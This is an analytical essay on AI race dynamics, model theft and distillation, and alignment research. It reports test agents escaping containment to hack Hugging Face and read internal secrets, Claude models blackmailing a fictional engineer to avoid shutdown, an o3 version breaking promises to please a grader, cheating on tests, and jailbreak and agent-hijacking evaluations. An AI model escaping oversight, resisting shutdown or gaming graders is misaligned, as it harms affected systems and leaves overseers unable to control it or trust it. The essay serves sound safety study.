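The most serious known failure of testing at a leading developer happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, chiefly a research model used only internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce safeguards to learn what a model could do without them. They then have to rely on the isolated environment and on the people watching the model.

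Both had shown signs of failing weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report, as described by Fortune (2026) and in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and on-call staff decide that the test does not need to stop |
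| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, some belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

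OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so part of the cause was a fault in the models, which a faster response would not have fixed.

The timeline shows that OpenAI missed or misjudged its warnings, but not why. Staff who let a test continue after an alert may have been trying to meet a deadline, or they may have thought the alert was minor. Evidence that a manager refused to stop the test because a rival was about to release a model would show that competition contributed, but no such evidence is public.

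### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta also wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

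The state makes several more specific allegations:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.
- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack.
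- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, and California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide those details. The state still has to prove all of these claims. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers dangerous.

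In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

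Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. If OpenAI's culture were the main cause, companies with a different culture should have had less trouble. Competitive pressure on all the labs could explain the pattern, but so could a technical problem that none of them has solved. A shared technical problem would not excuse OpenAI for continuing after a warning.

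The lawsuit is stronger evidence of haste than of competition, because a company can hurry to meet investors' expectations of growth as well as to stay ahead of a close rival.

### A race game with human players

Experiments can come closer to isolating the cause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either "safe" development, which moved them forward 1 step, or "unsafe" development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

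The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth, and after each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average race had nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. Players also earned points in each round:

- 1 each if both played safe
- 2 each if both played unsafe
- 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose differently

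Unsafe play carried a delayed risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything under the 90% maximum. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept their points from the rounds.

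The payoffs below are the first player's expected points, calculated from these rules, in a nine-round race where each player keeps to one choice throughout.

| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, a player does better by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching what they expect the rival to do. Both players then do far better if both play safe than if both play unsafe, but they can still end up playing unsafe if they distrust each other.

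Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who liked risk, as measured by a separate test, to play unsafe more often, but found no such relationship. They added the 10% condition later.

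The null result contrasts with the predictions of a formal model that Fernández Domingos and Han built, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With its main settings, the model predicts unsafe play in 98% of choices when the maximum risk is 60%, but in only about 2% when it is 90%. Real players did not change their behaviour nearly so sharply. Calculations of what rational developers would do may therefore overstate how much a greater danger would restrain them.

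In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, covering 2,888 choices by 338 people, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. This fits the role of distrust in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm stops only if it expects its rival to stop too.

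The finding in the title, that falling behind leads people to take risks, has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, each additional step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. When the participant had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of playing unsafe again increased with the participant's lead.

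The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe development earned more points in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. A version with a single player, or with a prize for everyone who finished, would distinguish the two explanations. In addition, a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm careful developers too.

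### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had seven AI models each play the game against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 made the unsafe choice 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and human players 56%.

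The same payoffs therefore produced very different behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting what a developer will do from its incentives alone. People responded most to what their opponent had just done, while Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. When the prompt's sentence about how much risk the company's executive liked was changed from the most cautious version to the boldest, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

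Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as the groups grew, contrary to what some of the formal models would predict. But the payoffs per round and the prompt length also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of that prediction.

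The models may also have made these choices without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the rules and races in progress. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of a race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The stronger models may have done better, but their plausible moves don't prove it. The results are more useful as a warning about simulating AI races with language models than as evidence about companies.

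### Role-playing a longer race

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* includes some of the detail that these experiments leave out. Players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its research effort and chooses up to two other actions of almost any kind, and it may keep its plans secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

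*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, the technology companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Races were commonly close, and teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

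The difference between what the companies in the games told governments and what they did deserves attention because much of the real-world evidence consists of public frameworks and statements. Many of the players also knew the subject. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were played with groups from AI companies.

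Still, the designers built the game around a race to advanced AI, so players were likely to race. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They did not count how often companies neglected safety or run a version without rivals for comparison. Their results are best read as expert observations of how a race might unfold.

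### Reasons to be careful despite rivals

Competition does not always lower safety standards. More than half of the companies with safety frameworks announced them in 2025, when competition was already intense. GovAI notes that these frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. A safety policy can thus spread from one company to its rivals and then become a legal requirement. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a project, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause just when a pause was becoming a more realistic prospect.

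Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Businesses are unlikely to buy agents that might attack their systems. California's demand for OpenAI's profits, and OpenAI's pause after the break-in, show that a failure can be expensive even when the victim is another company. Like the caution in Choi and colleagues' model, these incentives apply mainly to accidents that a company survives, and only if outsiders can trace the accidents to the company.

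Rivals also sometimes cooperate on safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Fortune reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was sharing its lessons so that other developers could improve their containment and monitoring. Sharing this kind of knowledge gives away little of a company's lead. A delay of several months would give away much more, so a company's willingness to share is limited evidence that it would accept such a delay.

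Google DeepMind's Hassabis and Anthropic's Amodei went further in January 2026, when both said they favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, competition is why they have not already slowed down, and their statements support the models more directly than any of the games do. But neither had to act on his statement unless every competitor paused. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. That was consistent with Amodei's statement, but a company that never intended to slow down could have done the same.

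## How advanced AI can be stolen or copied

A company that slowed down for safety would still have to protect its best model from rivals that didn't slow down. An AI developer has four things worth taking: its model weights, its secret training methods, its chips or computing access, and its models' outputs.

| What someone takes | What they gain | What else they need | How long the advantage lasts |
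|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete model, to run or modify | Chips to run it, and engineers | Until other developers catch up with that model |
| Secret methods | A better or cheaper way to train models | Data, chips and money for a training run | Until the method becomes widely known or a better one replaces it |
| Chips or computing access | The capacity to train or run models | A model, or the data and methods to train one | Years for a chip, hours to weeks for a hijacked account |
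| Outputs | Some of the model's abilities | A capable model to train on them, and chips | Until the original developer releases a better model |

### What each one is worth

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, calls model weights the companies' crown jewels. She says the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so getting them out of a company unnoticed is hard but possible. A thief who has them avoids months of research and the cost of a training run.

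The head start from stolen weights shrinks with time. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If that gap held, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model on its release day would gain about seven months. Stealing a model older than that would give it little that Chinese companies could not already build. But a stolen model that could help someone design a weapon could still do so after the head start was gone.

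Secret methods are harder to protect than weights because they don't sit in one file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Toner adds that researchers often take this knowledge with them when they change employers, which blurs the line between theft and ordinary hiring.

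Training data is worth stealing too. Developers pay for carefully written examples and for people's rankings of a model's answers, and a rival that obtains this data can train its own models on it.

Stolen chip designs are of little use to most thieves, because the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the factories that could make the chips. Stolen chips are more useful, and so is access to someone else's chips. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google security researchers who describe criminals hijacking a company's access to AI models and reselling it. The criminals ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day for some victims, and $1 million for a few before the victims cut them off. A million dollars would pay for a lot of use of an existing model, but it is less than 1% of the cost of developing a leading one from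 scratch.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual benchmark for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. They then defined five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

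| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The top security level does not guarantee protection against theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers who have a state's resources and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

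The difference between SL4 and SL5 is partly how much a state wants the model. A company with SL4 security could therefore become vulnerable without any change in its security if its newest model were important enough for a foreign intelligence service to prioritize stealing it. An AI that can replace top researchers would probably be that important.

Leading developers do not publicly say which level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did say that it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers from stealing the weights, but it did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. That is closest to SL3, though both the statement and the model are now old.

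Indirect evidence suggests that nobody has reached SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, still calls for a national effort to achieve it, and the published SL5 standard is only a first revision. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also read secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The agents did not have to break in from outside, so the incident mostly raises doubts about OpenAI's protection against insiders, which SL3 is supposed to provide.

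### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The main breaches of AI companies reported in 2026 do not change that, because the thieves took other things:

- In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks that much of it could help train advanced models.
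- In October, criminals broke into Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, and a second attack reached its development machines through a cloud provider. Greig reports that the stolen material included billing records, login secrets and datasets, and does not mention weights.

In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone with access leaked them online. Because Meta was already distributing the model, the leak is weak evidence of how well companies protect models they don't share.

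The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. An intelligence service has good reason to keep quiet about a theft, and the victim may do the same. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

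The clearest insider case involves Linwei Ding, who took large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's own AI chips, while working there in 2022 and 2023. Toner reports that Ding's conviction in January 2026 was the first under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI. The verdict came more than two years after the theft, and several generations of models had been released and replaced by then. Such slow punishment may still deter other employees, but it cannot restore a company's lead of a few months.

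A single conviction is also a poor guide to how common insider theft is. Ding left evidence for prosecutors because he copied files, but an employee who memorised a training method and described it to a new employer might leave none.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known efforts to copy American AI used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies that distil a rival's model without permission often open accounts under false identities and send the model questions that draw on an ability they want to copy, such as programming.

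Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to a wire report carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two senators in a letter on 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so no single account need have looked suspicious.

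In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each company.

| Company | What the advisory alleges |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
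| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting models' reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

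The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than an accusation that the government ordered them.

According to a news report carried by WDEZ, Anthropic said in September that it had found distillation by seven China-based labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi, and that the Alibaba campaign was still the largest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which was a distillation campaign.

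### How China and the companies replied

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusation in June. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's government did respond, with Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributing the country's progress in AI to its own technological strength and urging the United States not to make unfounded accusations.

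*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard; it had said in July that many American companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li object that the advisory provided no evidence.

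The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner notes, for example, that academics distil commercial models for research. But the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of use, and calling the technique neutral does not answer it. The objection about evidence is stronger because, although the advisory is specific about companies and dates, outsiders cannot check its claims without the underlying account records.

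Attribution is also difficult because a large grey market resells access to American models in China, where American companies do not offer their services. Lawfare reports that the market's customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so some traffic from fraudulent accounts has nothing to do with training a rival model. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that resellers sometimes record their customers' conversations and sell them. A developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without opening an account.

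### Why copying outputs is different from stealing a model

A model's weights determine how it responds to any question. A company that distils the model sees only its responses to the questions the company asked, and has to train a different set of weights to imitate them. The resulting model may do well on similar questions and much worse on others.

Distillation also yields too little data to replace pre-training. Toner says frontier models are trained on multiple trillions of words. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 1,000 words, the whole campaign would supply 28.8 billion words, less than 3% of a single trillion. Distillation is much more useful in post-training, which needs far less data. Toner concludes that it lets Chinese developers speed up or skip some stages of their work, but does not let them steal an entire model.

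Distillation also leaves the original developer some control. The developer can close accounts and can release a better model, which the copier would have to query from scratch. It has no such control over a stolen copy running on someone else's chips. Distillation and theft also differ legally. American companies treat distillation by competitors as a breach of contract, although Toner thinks it might count as taking trade secrets when it recreates a rival's training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that US export controls do not cover distillation.

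There is less agreement about how much distillation has helped China. The advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models, and argues that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. Toner, who testified before the Alibaba accusation and the advisory, thought distillation was probably not even the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and stressed that their researchers are innovative. The number of exchanges cannot settle this because it measures how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Better evidence would be whether Chinese models fall further behind when American companies cut off access.

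### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Stealing weights used to require skilled people and a lot of time, and AI is reducing the need for both. Anthropic's report covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. One group with apparent links to the Russian state used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. In another attack, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

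Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can now, at least in theory, get around a new defence faster than defenders can build another. But its evidence comes from cases where people misused its models, and does not include attacks that failed because defenders had already used AI to find and fix the flaw.

Unlike most victims, frontier developers can also search their own code for flaws with their strongest models, sometimes before anyone else has access to those models. Fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker. The hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. If developers keep this advantage, AI could eventually make their software harder to break into than it was before.

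Finding software flaws does less to stop an employee from copying files or a criminal from logging in with a stolen password. Developers also depend on suppliers such as Mercor, which may have weaker security and fewer people to install fixes. AI therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders for now, though this is clearer for attacks on suppliers and ordinary businesses than for attacks on the best-protected model weights.

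This also makes RAND's levels harder to maintain, because they depend on what attackers can do, and Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a lone hacker with good AI agents can now do what took a criminal syndicate in 2024, a company needs SL3 security to stop someone SL2 was once meant to stop.

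## What a rushed or stolen system lacks

A thief who gets past a developer's security does not get everything that made the model safe to use, and a company in a race may not have finished it. Five layers make a model safer in use:

- Trained-in behaviour is the set of habits that post-training gives a model, such as refusing to help with a weapon or admitting that a task failed. It is the only layer stored in the weights.
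- Testing looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before anyone relies on the model.
- Monitoring consists of the people and software that watch the model at work and can stop it.
- Access limits control who can use the model, which requests get through, and which files and tools the model can reach.
- Staff knowledge covers what the test records leave out. An engineer may remember, for example, that an earlier version faked its results on long tasks.

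| Layer | Rushed release | Theft of finished weights | Theft of an unfinished model | Unauthorised distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behaviour | Present, but with more gaps | Kept, at least until the thief trains the model further | Mostly missing | Only what shows in the copied answers |
| Testing | Shorter | Complete, but the thief may not have the results | Little or none | None; the student is a new model |
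| Monitoring | Present, perhaps with too few staff | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Access limits | Present, perhaps looser | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Staff who know its faults | Present, with less time to find them | Lost, unless the thief is an insider | Lost, and the staff knew less | Lost; the copier's staff must learn the student's faults |

Safeguards can fail even when a developer has them. OpenAI was monitoring its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue after an alert. A thief can also rebuild some of what a stolen system lacks. A state laboratory would have its own engineers and monitoring software, but its engineers would have to discover the model's faults while using it.

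Stolen weights lose value quickly, so a thief has reason to take a model as early as possible, perhaps before its developer has finished safety training. Such a thief would have none of the five layers.

### A model without safety training

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader scores highly. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

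Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite, while another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was seeking a high score over its developer's approval.

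The first tests used trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. This rise was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main tests. When the conflict in the documents was instead between users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less during training.

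Another test measured honesty by how often the model broke a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
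| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its word, and usually did when its documents linked honesty to a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. A thief who copied the weights at this stage might therefore get a model that behaves well only when something suggests a grader is checking.

When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, the method wrongly showed the model slightly favouring the grader on three of four tests. But a constant error of this kind would not explain why the effect grew during training. The experiment also did not compare these versions with the same versions after safety training, so it cannot show how much of the problem such training would have removed.

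Safety training might not have removed all of the model's tendency to seek high scores. A model with this tendency will also score well on alignment tests, so the developer may see nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues point out that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished model, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Safety training is still necessary, but even a thief who steals finished weights may get a milder form of the same fault.

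A gap in safety training can cause trouble even when the developer did not skip the work. In 2025 Anthropic found that, in a test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a mismatch between the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, and the test, in which the model worked as an agent with tools. They think that without relevant training, the model reverted to what it had learned in pre-training, treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it the way an AI in science fiction might.

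The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the character Anthropic trained, so a thief who presented the model as their own product might get less of that behaviour than expected.

### Which alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fill the gap by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

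| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice in the last row had little in common with the test, because the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. A good result after such training is therefore better evidence that the model will behave well in other new situations. The model trained on this advice also did best in a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from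 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training a model on scenarios similar to its alignment tests is risky for a developer in a hurry. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A rushed company could fix the faults its tests found, see a good score and release the model without noticing that the same faults remained in other situations.

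The best method used the least text, so the training itself need not take long. Most of the work was in finding the method. When the researchers left out one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They learned that this step mattered by comparing many versions, which is the kind of work a rushed developer would cut. Anthropic has published the method, so rivals and thieves can use it too, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently.

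Other results are less consistent. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its post-training. The effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had more success with documents about the model's specification, its developer's written account of how it should behave. Two models with identical later training adopted different values depending on which specification the documents described. The studies used different documents and models, so their results may not conflict, but they show that a developer cannot assume the effects of this training will last.

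In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a more pessimistic view from inside Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues described methods that had worked on one problem, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. A thief would run the model with new tools, on new tasks and perhaps in a new language, which is a very different context from the one in which the developer trained and tested it.

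Monitoring is also becoming harder. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A thief with the weights could use such tools, but would first have to build or steal them. A company that had only distilled the model could not inspect the original.

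### Government tests of Chinese open models

Open models, whose weights the developer publishes, are the closest public equivalent to stolen ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has compared several of them with American models.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek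 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one of these tests, a DeepSeek agent tried to send out users' login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

By July 2026 the picture was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered what was probably the most capable open model at its release:

- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI developed automatically, though not as long as American closed models.
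- It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak.
- It refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, where the request did not sound malicious.
- It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

That same month, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it much weaker at hacking than the strongest models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of building software attacks, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block any of this work, so its lack of skill was the main limit on the harm it could do.

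CAISI is an American government body, and the announcement of its DeepSeek results included a statement from the commerce secretary that American AI "dominates". That is a reason to read its comparisons carefully, although its praise for parts of GLM-5.2 suggests that it does not report only what favours American companies.

A bigger limitation is that the GLM-5.2 comparison does not separate the effect of the models' training from that of the filters around them. In the tests of safeguards and hijacking, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' outer filters on, as customers would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without such filters. This is a fair way to judge what a criminal could do with each product. But a stolen American model would have no filters either, so it would probably do worse than the American models did in these tests.

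These evaluations provide strong evidence about how easily people could misuse Chinese models, but little evidence about the risk of losing control of them. A model that builds a software attack when asked is doing what its user wants. This is dangerous if the user is a criminal, but it is not evidence that the model has the wrong goals or would act against the people running it. A model could also refuse every malicious request and still deceive its developer to get a better score.

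A private test by the security firm Irregular addresses that question more directly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions. The model may have had the wrong goals, or it may have misread the instructions or lost track of them. In a report on Chinese open models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is true of American models too, especially as models get better at recognising tests.

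### Whether a stolen model stays aligned

Copying a model does not change it, so if a developer's training has made a model honest, a stolen copy is just as honest when the thief first gets it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", although he remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, a thief with less skill at alignment than the developer could end up with a safer system by stealing a model than by rushing to build a similar one.

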